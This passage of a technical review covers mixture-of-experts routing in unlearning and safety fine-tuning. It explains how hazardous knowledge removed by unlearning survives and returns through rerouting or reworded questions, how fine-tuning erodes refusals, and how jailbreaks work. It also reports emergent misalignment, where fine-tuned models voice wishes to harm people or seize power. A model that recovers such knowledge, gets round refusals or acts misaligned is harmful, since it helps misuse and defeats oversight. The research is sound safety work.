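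The changes to individual experts also varied widely around their average of 0.0006. In layers 0 to 16, nearly all the experts changed by a moderate amount. In layers 36 to 47, large groups hardly changed while a few scattered experts changed more, so the experts that learned the task changed more than the average. The audio questions probably rarely selected the groups that hardly changed, though He and colleagues don't relate the changes to expert load. If so, many idle experts in the upper layers kept almost exactly their old weights, while idle experts in the lower layers changed moderately.

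A researcher could test this conclusion directly by swapping the router rows between the original and trained models and measuring the accuracy of both. If reinforcement learning improved accuracy mainly by changing the routes, the original model with the trained rows would show most of the improvement.

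## Unlearning experiments: what survives in experts that are no longer chosen

Machine unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as dangerous technical information, the text of a copyrighted book or facts about a private person. When a mixture-of-experts model stops answering questions on the subject, training may have erased the knowledge from the experts that held it, or it may have left those experts intact and changed the routing so that the questions bypass them.

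Training combines a loss on the forget set, which contains what the model should lose, with a loss on the retain set, on which it should behave as before. The experiments here use four common versions:

| Method | Effect on the forget set | Effect on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Raises the prediction loss | None |
| Gradient difference | Raises the prediction loss | Lowers the prediction loss |
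| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | Pushes the probability of the text below its original value, with a force that fades as the probability falls | Lowers the prediction loss |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Pushes hidden states in chosen layers towards a random vector | Holds hidden states near their original values |

Most of the tests use WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Random guessing scores 25%, so the goal is to lower the WMDP score to 25% without lowering the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. A model broken by training would score about 25% on both.

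### Why the router moves

In a layer that uses softmax probabilities directly as gate weights, ordinary training raises the scores of selected experts that help predict the text and lowers the scores of unselected experts. Gradient ascent reverses both changes, and eventually some unselected experts replace selected ones.

In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that the optimizer can change the router more easily than the experts, because one matrix controls routing to every expert in a layer. They observed larger gradients on the router weights than on the expert weights.

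### Queries that go elsewhere

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, were the first to document this shift. They applied the four methods to Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the untuned DeepSeek model, six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer handled most of the tokens in the WMDP forget set. As gradient ascent went on, the experts chosen for this text overlapped steadily less with those the pretrained model had chosen. The overlap also fell when they froze the routers, because changes in earlier layers altered the routers' inputs.

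Zhuang and colleagues call this a shortcut because the forget loss improves partly by sending the text to experts that never held the knowledge. Gradient ascent then damages those experts, while the ones that do hold the knowledge are no longer chosen and stop receiving gradient. Zhuang and colleagues attribute most of the model's decline in general ability to the damage to experts that never held the knowledge.

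Their own control runs support the shortcut but not this explanation of the damage. They repeated gradient ascent while allowing only some of the weights to train:

| What could train | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.0 |
| Experts and routers | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
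| Routers only | 25.3 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 33.2 |
| Experts only | 25.4 | 32.4 | 26.0 | 34.4 |

In the runs that trained only the routers, every expert kept its pretrained weights. Both models still fell to chance on the hazardous questions, and their general ability fell as far as in the other runs. Misrouting alone can therefore cause all of this damage, and a model can score at chance even if no expert has lost anything. The models were close to broken, with MMLU scores around 30%, so their low WMDP scores don't show that unlearning affected hazardous knowledge in particular.

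### Unlearning through one expert

Zhuang and colleagues' remedy is to train almost nothing. Their method, SEUF, takes a sample of the forget set, finds the expert with the highest average gate weight anywhere in the model, and trains only that expert and its router. An anchor loss penalizes the router for moving away from the chosen expert. Only 0.06% of the parameters train. These are some of the results on WMDP:

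| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| Gradient ascent, one expert | 29.9 | 50.1 | 27.0 | 51.0 |
| RMU, many experts | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| RMU, one expert | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| RMU, one random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

The method preserves far more general ability at a similar level of forgetting. The anchor loss contributes little to this. In a run on DeepSeek, MMLU was 54.4% without the anchor and at most 54.9% with it. Everything before the chosen layer is frozen, so the hidden states that reach its router can't drift, and there is little for an anchor to correct.

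On DeepSeek, RMU through a randomly chosen expert lowered the WMDP score to 27.2%, slightly below the score from RMU through the best-matched expert. This result is harder to explain if unlearning works by removing knowledge from the expert that holds it. A random expert probably holds little of the hazardous knowledge, so training it can't have removed much. But RMU only has to make the hidden states useless for answering, and any expert that processes enough of the text can do that by adding a large, irrelevant vector to them.

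On Qwen, the random expert did much worse than the chosen one. It also did worse on RWKU, a test of facts about well-known people, scored by word overlap with the correct answer. The chosen expert lowered DeepSeek's score on it from 53.8% to 1.3%, while the random one lowered it to 11.8%. Choosing the right expert helps, but a large part of the forgetting doesn't depend on it. All these figures come from single runs.

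Training more experts during unlearning lowered general ability further. With gradient ascent on DeepSeek at the same level of forgetting, MMLU was 51.0% after unlearning through the top expert, 46.5% through the top six in one layer, and 25.7%, about chance level, through the top six across different layers. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that one expert is best. This conclusion concerns preserving general ability and leaves open how much knowledge remains in the experts that the method never trains.

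### Holding the routes in place

Zhu and colleagues argue that a single expert can't hold everything the forget set covers, and that the router can still drift under a soft penalty. Their method, GRIP, keeps every expert trainable and puts a hard limit on how the router may change.

Let $x$ be a token's hidden state and $\Delta_j$ the proposed change to expert $j$'s row in the router. GRIP requires

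$$\Delta_j \cdot x = 0 \;\text{ if } x \text{ selected expert } j, \qquad \Delta_j \cdot x \le \tau_j(x) \;\text{ otherwise}$$

for retain-set hidden states $x$, where $\tau_j(x)$ is the gap between expert $j$'s score and the lowest score among the selected experts. Selected experts keep their scores, and the others may rise but not far enough to displace one. The software enforces this approximately, on one small batch of retain text at a time, and training takes 1.71 times as long.

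A variant that needs less compute runs ordinary unlearning without constraints. It then uses least squares to compute a single correction to each router, so that the router's scores on the altered hidden states match the original scores.

Zhu and colleagues measure routing stability on the retain set, as the Jaccard index between the experts selected before and after unlearning. Zhuang and colleagues tracked overlap on the forget set, where a drop shows that the model is routing text away from the old experts. A drop in stability on the retain set shows collateral drift, because the model should process that text as before.

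Here are the main results with RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose untuned MMLU score is about 70% in this setup:

| Version | WMDP (cybersecurity) | MMLU | Routing stability, retain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on the router | 26 | 35 | 0.43 |
| Frozen router | 26 | 32 | 0.57 |
| SEUF | 25 | 58 | 0.89 |
| GRIP, limits during training | 24 | 65 | 0.96 |
| GRIP, correction after training | 28 | 66 | 0.99 |

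For a model that selects eight experts, a stability of 0.43 means that roughly five stayed the same, and 0.96 means that nearly all did. With gradient difference and no limits, stability fell to 0.21, or about three of the eight.

The last row is the most informative. Its experts went through unlearning without any limits, as in the first row, and only the routers changed afterwards. MMLU rose from 35% to 66%, so most of the general ability that RMU seemed to destroy was still in the model, but the router had stopped using it properly. This agrees with Zhuang and colleagues' routers-only runs and again suggests that damage to bystander experts is a smaller part of the problem than misrouting.

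Stable routes don't guarantee that abilities survive, though. On MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles, gradient difference reduced the score for knowledge the model should keep to 4.3. After corrections brought routing stability back to between 0.96 and 1.00, that score was still only 9 to 11, while the same corrections to RMU gave about 40. Plain gradient ascent on the forget set, which is half of gradient difference, evidently damages the experts themselves.

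Another weakness of GRIP is that it constrains routing on the retain set, while its main claim is about forget queries. Zhu and colleagues expect the constraint to keep forget queries with their original experts too, because both kinds of text share the same router rows. They also tried constraining the forget set directly, which did little to protect general ability (41% on MMLU). But they report no routing stability for the forget set under any version, so their expectation about forget queries remains an inference.

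### The knowledge that came back

The most direct evidence on bypassed experts comes from scoring an unlearned model on the forget questions while it uses the experts that the pretrained router would have chosen. Zhu and colleagues did this for three versions. They also tested them, with their normal routing, on reworded questions and on questions that followed five worked examples:

| Version | Normal questions | Original experts | Reworded, or with examples |
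|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on the router | 26 | 37 | 37 to 38 |
| SEUF | 25 | 33 | 33 to 34 |
| GRIP, limits during training | 24 | 27 | 28 to 29 |
| Model without experts | 25 | not applicable | 27 to 28 |

When unlearning placed no limits on the router, sending the questions back to their original experts raised the score by 11 points. The knowledge behind those points was still in the weights, but testing the model with its new routing had missed it. The same rerouting raised the score by 8 points after SEUF and by 3 points after GRIP, a gain Zhu and colleagues consider within the noise.

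They call these figures recovery rates, but they are differences in percentage points, not the share of lost knowledge that returned. That share depends on the untuned model's score, which they don't give. If that score was near the smaller Qwen1.5 model's 42%, the original experts restored about two thirds of what unlearning had removed, and less if it was higher.

The test probably understates what the experts retained. Unlearning had also changed the hidden states that reached them, so an intact expert could fail because its input was wrong. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because Zhu and colleagues scored the original experts only on questions whose routes had changed. If the normal score covers all the questions, part of the difference could come from the choice of questions.

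The reworded questions recovered as much knowledge as the original experts did, and anyone who can prompt the model could ask them. They may have sent tokens back to the old experts, but Zhu and colleagues don't report which experts handled them. Either way, the knowledge was easy to recover.

A further comparison tests the two differences between GRIP and SEUF separately. With hard limits on the router, training one expert left 7 points recoverable, and training all of them left 3. With the soft penalty, training all the experts left 7 points recoverable and lowered MMLU to 47%. The better result seems to need both stable routing and training all the experts. This fits the idea that several experts share the knowledge, though the gaps are only a few points.

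### Experts that the retain set rarely reaches

Xie and colleagues' formula for one expert's gradient under unlearning showed why a single retain weight can't protect every expert. They trace the damage to a mismatch in routing. When the retain set is Wikipedia text, many of the experts that process the most hazardous text receive few retain tokens, and so little protection.

Their method, TRACE, has two parts. It trains only the experts with unusually high use on the forget set, those above the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, and freezes everything else. It then gives more weight to the retain tokens that happen to reach those experts, until the weighted use of each expert on retain text comes close to its use on forget text. The next table shows each part added to gradient difference. The WMDP scores average the cybersecurity and biology questions:

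| Version | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 53.9 | 59.5 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| Gradient difference | 25.6 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 37.2 |
| Heavily used experts only | 26.6 | 57.3 | 24.9 | 53.4 |
| The same, with reweighted retain text | 27.1 | 58.2 | 26.4 | 55.4 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from freezing the other experts and the routers. Reweighting adds 1 to 2 points, which modestly supports the idea that the mismatch is a cause of damage on this benchmark. In the same tests, SEUF scored 49.2% and 45.5% on MMLU, so several heavily used experts can be trained without the loss that Zhuang and colleagues found when they trained more than one.

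Reweighting mattered more in an experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which aimed to remove the text of the Harry Potter books and keep facts from a fan wiki. The score on those facts was 62.5 before unlearning, 55.2 with selection alone and 66.0 with reweighting. The rise above 62.5 means that the model learned new facts from the retain set. Reweighting can only raise the retain weights, so it also trains the model harder on retain text overall. Some of the gain may come from that extra training rather than from targeting particular experts, and none of the three versions compared tests this by raising all the retain weights equally.

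A separate comparison is better evidence for the mismatch. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a retain set of ordinary biology and cybersecurity texts, whose tokens are routed more like those in the hazardous texts, plain gradient difference did about as well as TRACE.

TRACE leaves the knowledge in the frozen experts untouched by design. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether any of it could be recovered.

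### How far this applies to other fine-tunes

Unlearning rewards the router for avoiding an expert, but fine-tuning on contracts doesn't, because an expert that mostly processes poetry receives few contract tokens and avoiding it on poems would do nothing to lower the loss. If poems do change routes, the cause is a side effect, such as a shared shift in the hidden states. A poetry expert also never goes through the early stage of unlearning, when the forget text still reaches the experts that hold the knowledge and training degrades them. Its weights should therefore survive an ordinary fine-tune at least as well as the bypassed experts' weights survived unlearning, and the routes to it may survive better.

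The drift on retain text is closer to what an ordinary fine-tune might cause, since the objective doesn't target it. It was large in the unconstrained runs even though a retain loss opposed it, and a plain fine-tune on contracts has no such loss. But RMU and gradient ascent disrupt hidden states far more than learning to write contracts does. The sizes of these shifts therefore poorly predict drift in domain training, which also depends heavily on the model and the learning rate.

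Fine-tuning that replaces an old behaviour is closer to unlearning. When a developer trains a model to change its answers to certain questions, an expert whose output favours the old answers raises the loss on those questions, so the gradient lowers that expert's gate weight, as it does in unlearning. Once the router stops choosing the expert, training stops changing it, and the old answers could remain there. This follows from the router's gradient, but none of the three groups tested it. They also worked with knowledge that a test can score as right or wrong, whereas a habit such as refusing harmful requests may be stored in other parts of the model.

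### What a test through normal routing can certify

An ordinary behaviour test scores the answers a model gives using whichever experts its routers choose. If the questions are varied enough, the test can establish how the current model responds to similar questions, but not that the knowledge has left the weights, as the routers-only runs and the 11 recovered points both show.

This limit applies to language models in general. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that accuracy, perplexity and tests for whether a text was in the training data are not enough to show how much a model has forgotten. Small changes near the output can lower the scores while the internal features stay intact. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small change to the router can also hide knowledge that remains in the model.

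The choice of questions also matters a great deal. Zhuang and colleagues attacked a DeepSeek model that had been unlearned through one expert, using 400 prompts optimized to make it begin a compliant answer. Its score on the forgotten facts stayed at 1%. Zhu and colleagues raised the score of a different one-expert model from 25% to 33% or more by rewording the questions or adding examples. These results don't strictly conflict, because the models, methods and subjects differ. But the optimized prompts mainly tested whether the model would refuse to answer, and a model that has lost its route to a fact may not refuse.

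Restoring the original experts gives stronger evidence, but only if the answers return, which shows that the knowledge survived. If they don't, the knowledge may still be there in a form that the altered hidden states fail to draw out, or that another combination of experts would reveal. Low scores aren't enough either when the aim is for the model to look as if it had never seen the text. On MUSE, Zhu and colleagues found that every version, with or without experts, reacted to the forgotten articles differently from a model trained without them.

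The pretrained routing is also not necessarily the right target. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that had never trained on the forget set would have learned a somewhat different router, and retraining a large model to find that router is too expensive.

This uncertainty matters more when people can download the weights. They can change the routes or train the model further, so a low score on the original questions is weak evidence that they can't recover the removed knowledge. People who can use a model only through its developer's service can't choose its experts, so a broad behaviour test that includes reworded questions covers most of what they could extract.

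## Safety tests: what narrow fine-tuning does to refusals and other behaviour

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can accidentally undo this training. Wei and colleagues saw a mild case in OLMoE, which refused fewer harmful requests after they fine-tuned it on school mathematics, even though they had frozen most of its experts.

Routing is a plausible cause when fine-tuning weakens refusals. Several studies have found that refusals depend on particular experts, and that disabling these experts makes a model answer harmful requests even with its weights unchanged.

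### Safety routing drift

*Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026 as *SafeMoE*, after the method it proposes) defines safety routing drift as the KL divergence between the probabilities a router gives the experts on a harmful request in the safety-trained model and those it gives them after fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues measure it at the last token of the request, just before the model starts its answer.

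They fine-tuned the chat versions of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in two ways. One run used 5,500 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with harmless answers. The other mixed 5,000 dialogue summaries from the SAMSum dataset with 500 harmful examples. At intervals they measured drift on the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and used another model, Llama Guard 4, to judge whether the answers were unsafe.

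Drift and the share of unsafe answers rose together during training and were strongly correlated in all three models. The harmful mixture raised both much more than Alpaca did. Alpaca covers many subjects, so the harmless run was not a narrow fine-tune, but it changed the routing of harmful requests without any harmful training data. Kim and colleagues report drift only on harmful requests, so it isn't clear whether fine-tuning disturbs the routing of those requests in particular or of all requests.

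Their main experiments trained LoRA weights on the attention layers alone. The routers and experts kept their original weights, so the drift came entirely from changed hidden states. After this kind of fine-tuning on the summaries and harmful examples, OLMoE gave unsafe answers to 62% of the harmful requests, up from 0%. Freezing all the experts, whether the routers selected them often or never, did not preserve the model's behaviour.

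### A penalty on the routes of harmful requests

SafeMoE tries to prevent the loss by holding the routing of harmful requests in place:

1. Before training, the safety-trained model reads 100 harmful requests, and the method stores every router's scores for the last token of each.
2. Ordinary fine-tuning runs for one pass through the data.
3. The current model reads the 100 requests again, and the method updates the weights to reduce the KL divergence from the stored routing, averaged over layers and requests.
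4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until training ends, after three passes.

The requests come without answers, so the penalty does not train the model on any refusals. The penalty adds about 2% to the training time. If the method processes the requests in batches of 32, the size that Kim and colleagues use for fine-tuning, it makes about 12 updates in a run with more than 500 ordinary ones.

Before comparing the two sets of probabilities, the method divides the raw scores by a temperature $\tau$. Suppose four experts have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With $\tau = 1$ their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and with $\tau = 0.5$ they are 0.86, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.002. A low temperature therefore makes the penalty depend mostly on the top-ranked experts. Kim and colleagues used the lowest value that reduced task performance by at most 1%.

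They tested the method on the summaries and on a second task, writing database queries in SQL, with 500 harmful examples in each training set:

| Model | Task | Unsafe answers before tuning (%) | After ordinary tuning (%) | With SafeMoE (%) | Task score, ordinary tuning | Task score, SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Summaries | 0 | 62 | 5 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| OLMoE | SQL | 0 | 64 | 17 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
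| Qwen1.5-MoE | Summaries | 3 | 49 | 0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | SQL | 3 | 37 | 1 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Summaries | 0 | 70 | 1 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | SQL | 0 | 72 | 4 | 70.1 | 69.1 |

The method restored most refusals with almost no loss of task performance. Results for the summaries were similar on HEx-PHI, a second set of harmful requests, where OLMoE's unsafe answers fell from 79.7% to 6.3%.

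The SafeMoE experiments also covered five larger models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral-8x22B), fine-tuned on only 500 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe answers from 1–7% to 67–84%, while SafeMoE kept it at 2–8%. SafeMoE also preserved some general ability. Mixtral's score on a corrected version of MMLU was 78.9 before tuning, 66.5 after ordinary tuning and 78.4 with SafeMoE.

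Kim and colleagues also trained all of OLMoE's weights on the summaries and harmful examples, so the harmful examples could change the experts themselves. Unsafe answers rose to 58% with ordinary tuning and to 2% with SafeMoE. The task scores were 50.4 and 51.0 respectively.

### Does the drift cause the lost refusals?

Kim and colleagues think so, and their results make SafeMoE a promising defence. They are weaker evidence about the mechanism.

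The correlation between routing drift and weaker refusals is the weakest part of the evidence. Any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate, and attention changes that grow with each step can both shift the routing and weaken refusals without one causing the other.

The penalty's success is only limited evidence that restoring the routing brought back the refusals, because the penalty can't change the routing alone. In the LoRA runs the routers were frozen, so the penalty could restore the old routes only by training the attention layers until harmful requests again produced hidden states like the old ones. Later layers also use those hidden states to produce the answer, so the refusals could have come back because the original experts ran again, or because the hidden states again represented the request as one to refuse. Training all the weights doesn't remove this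 ambiguity, since the gradient then also reaches the experts in earlier layers.

In OLMoE, routing drift was much larger in the upper layers. Penalizing drift only in layers 12 to 15 protected refusals much better than penalizing it in lower layers, and penalizing layers 8 to 15 worked about as well as penalizing all 16. Kim and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful requests from harmless ones only after the middle layers. The upper-layer penalty may also work better partly because it can correct more of the network. The gradient from a penalty on the router in layer 15 reaches the attention in all 16 layers, whereas the gradient from a penalty on layer 3 reaches only the first four.

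Two other results suggest that refusals can recover without a return to the original routing. SafeDelta, a rival method that undoes part of the weight change after fine-tuning, cut OLMoE's unsafe answers on the summaries from 62% to 13%, although Kim and colleagues say that none of the rival methods dealt with the drift in the upper layers. They also found that SafeMoE raised the probabilities of the top-ranked experts above their original values, so its penalty did more than restore the old routes. This may be why Qwen1.5-MoE ended up slightly safer than before tuning.

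The direct test is to force the fine-tuned model to use the safety-trained model's experts on harmful requests and see whether the refusals return. Kim and colleagues do not report running this test.

### Repairing the experts, the router or both

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the closest available experiments in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, but their goal was to teach models to resist jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it.

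Their method, RASA, pairs each jailbreak that works with the plain version of the same request, which the model refuses. It picks out the experts that run more often on the jailbreaks, about 10% to 15% of each layer. It then alternates between training those experts to refuse, with the router frozen, and training the router to treat the jailbreaks like the refused versions, with the experts frozen. The router training uses a KL penalty similar to SafeMoE's. Liang and colleagues use "safety-critical" for the chosen experts, through which harmful answers get out, whereas Kim and colleagues use it for the experts that support refusals.

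They also ran each kind of training alone, and both at once. These are the shares of jailbreaks that got a harmless answer when a model trained and faced its test on the same type of attack. FlipAttack scrambles the text of the request, and DeepInception hides it in nested stories:

| What trained | OLMoE, FlipAttack | OLMoE, DeepInception | Qwen3-30B, DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
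| Router only | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Chosen experts only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Both at once | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Both, alternating | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training the chosen experts alone produced nearly all of the improvement, while training the router alone produced none and made OLMoE worse on FlipAttack. Training the router along with the experts mainly limited side effects. Without router training, the OLMoE model trained on FlipAttack refused 12 percentage points more of the harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in XSTest.

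RASA's routing penalty is very similar to SafeMoE's. It restored no refusals when it could change only the router, but most of them when it could change the attention layers, which fits the view that SafeMoE works largely by repairing hidden states. The comparison is imperfect, though, because RASA's penalty matches the average routing of a batch of prompts, while SafeMoE's matches each request separately. Liang and colleagues also don't say how closely the router-only version matched its target. And because the original model fails to refuse jailbreaks, there may have been no refusals for the original routing to restore. That would also explain why SafeMoE did little when Liang and colleagues tried it against jailbreaks (on OLMoE, harmless answers to FlipAttack rose only from 0.47 to 0.53).

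Another of their experiments gives routing a larger part. They trained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse jailbreaks, then forced the model to use the original model's experts while it read each prompt:

| Attack | Untuned | All weights trained, own routes | All weights trained, original routes | RASA, own routes | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
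| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The fully trained model lost between half and three quarters of its gain when it used the original routes. Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut, in which training reduces harmful answers partly by routing jailbreaks to experts that already refuse, while leaving the other experts unchanged. Unlearning can similarly bypass knowledge without erasing it.

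Some of the drop may be general disruption, because the fully trained experts had adapted to the new routes and the old routes put them in combinations they had never trained in. RASA trains its experts with the router frozen, so the original routes were already close to the ones it had trained on. Forcing the fully trained model along equally unfamiliar routes unrelated to safety would have shown how much of the drop came from this disruption.

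They also tested whether their choice of experts mattered. Restoring the chosen experts to their original weights cut the share of harmless answers from 1.00 to 0.31, while restoring the same number of random experts cut it only to 0.92. This comparison is weak because most of the random experts had never trained, so restoring them changed little. A better comparison is training random experts to refuse. This worked as well as RASA on the attack used in training, but refusals of harmless questions rose by 22 to 72 points. Apparently, almost any sizeable group of experts can learn to refuse, and choosing them well mostly keeps the model from refusing harmless questions too.

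These experiments make it likely that routing changes contribute to changes in refusals, but not that they are the main cause when narrow fine-tuning weakens refusals. Nobody has run the forced-routing test on a model that lost its refusals by accident.

### Behaviour that spreads beyond its training domain

Fine-tuning can also add behaviour that was not in the training data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow, flawed task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The original 2025 experiment trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked about other things.

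Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated this on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, using LoRA on the attention and feed-forward layers. The models completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. One model completed that sentence by ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but with a threat at gunpoint when trained on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as emergently misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scores significantly worse than the one trained on secure code, which separates the effect from any general degradation that fine-tuning may cause.

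They ran almost every model with two random seeds. Only two of the 12 showed the effect both times. The paper doesn't sort its results by architecture, but the model families settle it:

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Mixture of experts | Runs with emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
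| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | No | 1 of 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | No | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | No | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | No | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | No | 0 of 2 |

Seven of the 12 are mixture-of-experts models, including every one above 70 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect (GPT-4o included) and suggest that size matters more than architecture, but their data can't separate the two. Size seems to matter among the mixture-of-experts models, although GPT-OSS-120B is an exception, but there is no 235-billion-parameter model without experts to compare them with. At smaller sizes there is no sign that architecture matters,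 since the 70-billion-parameter Llama models and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen models each showed the effect in one run out of four.

How size is measured also matters. The sizes are total parameter counts, but Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion parameters for each token, less than a third of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama models use. Measured by parameters used per token, Qwen3-235B, one of the two most affected models, would be smaller than models that were hardly affected.

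*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that insecure code lowered the alignment of Qwen3-235B and the larger Qwen3.5-397B, so the effect in large mixture-of-experts models is at least repeatable. The low count of two in 12 also depends on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned on the same sentences, perhaps because bad medical advice is much closer than bad code to questions about harming people.

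No published study appears to have measured routing in an emergently misaligned mixture-of-experts model. Researchers could use the open Qwen and DeepSeek models to find out whether such a model sends ordinary questions to different experts or to the same experts with altered weights or inputs.

### How a narrow change can reach every input

Research on models without mixture-of-experts layers suggests one way the change spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on risky financial advice or insecure code. They recorded the hidden states for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and took the difference as the shift for each prompt.

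Fine-tuning moved the training and test prompts in heavily overlapping directions. Reconstructing a test prompt's shift from the 128 main directions in which the training prompts had moved gave a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. Test prompts whose hidden states already resembled those of the training prompts moved more similarly to them. This link was measured at the last token of each prompt, and it was much weaker with an average over all tokens.

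Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced a similar effect to particular components. They fine-tuned three copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy they ranked the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) by how far each pushed the hidden state towards misaligned answers. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

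They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five attention heads with those of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. When they replaced random heads from the same layers instead, the rates were 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. The test used only nine prompts, and they looked for the cause only among attention heads, so the results can't show how much the feed-forward layers contributed.

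None of these models has a router, so the results are not evidence about routing. But a mixture-of-experts model also has attention layers, and harmful behaviour learned in those layers would affect even inputs that share no experts with the training data. The changes to attention could also alter how those inputs are routed, as they did in Kim and colleagues' LoRA runs.

The same reasoning applies to behaviour that a developer wants to keep. Freezing the rarely selected experts, or never routing tokens to them, gives little assurance that fine-tuning on contracts will leave the model's behaviour on other topics unchanged.

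### How old behaviour can survive

The opposite problem may also occur, where the new behaviour does not carry over to some inputs. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop flattering users, using examples that are nearly all business emails. The experts that run mostly for poetry or for Thai receive few of these tokens and may still favour the old behaviour. Attention layers will carry some of the change over to a Thai poem, but it is hard to predict how much.

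No experiment has tested this case directly. The nearest evidence comes from an attack on safety-trained models that Liang and colleagues built, which requires access to the weights. It adds text to a harmful request to make the model comply without using the experts that RASA had retrained. The attack succeeded on 85% of requests to the untuned OLMoE model, 12% with RASA, and 60% when all the weights had been trained on refusals, even though that last model had passed the ordinary tests almost perfectly. They didn't run an attack that ignores which experts the model uses, so it isn't clear how many of the successes depended on finding experts that still behaved in the old way.

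*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar failure that needs no access to the weights. GPT-4o models were trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The misalignment almost disappeared on the standard questions, but it returned on two of the eight when the prompt began with instructions resembling the original coding data. The same training sequence left hidden misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, a mixture-of-experts model. Experts that were rarely trained in the second stage could produce this pattern, because coding prompts select experts that friendly conversation seldom uses. But the study didn't measure routing, and a model without experts could also learn to behave differently when a prompt looks like code.

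### Checks for a fine-tune meant to change behaviour

A change can spread too far or not far enough, so developers need to test for both outside the training domain. The prompts should include ordinary questions on unrelated subjects, harmful requests with and without disguise, and, if the aim was to remove a behaviour, prompts that resemble the data that first produced it. Prompts of this last kind would have revealed the remaining behaviour in the GPT-4o models that passed the standard test.

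A test with few answers can also miss rare misalignment. A common test for emergent misalignment has eight questions with 30 answers each, 240 in total. If none of the answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (three divided by 240), or higher if answers to the same question tend to be alike.

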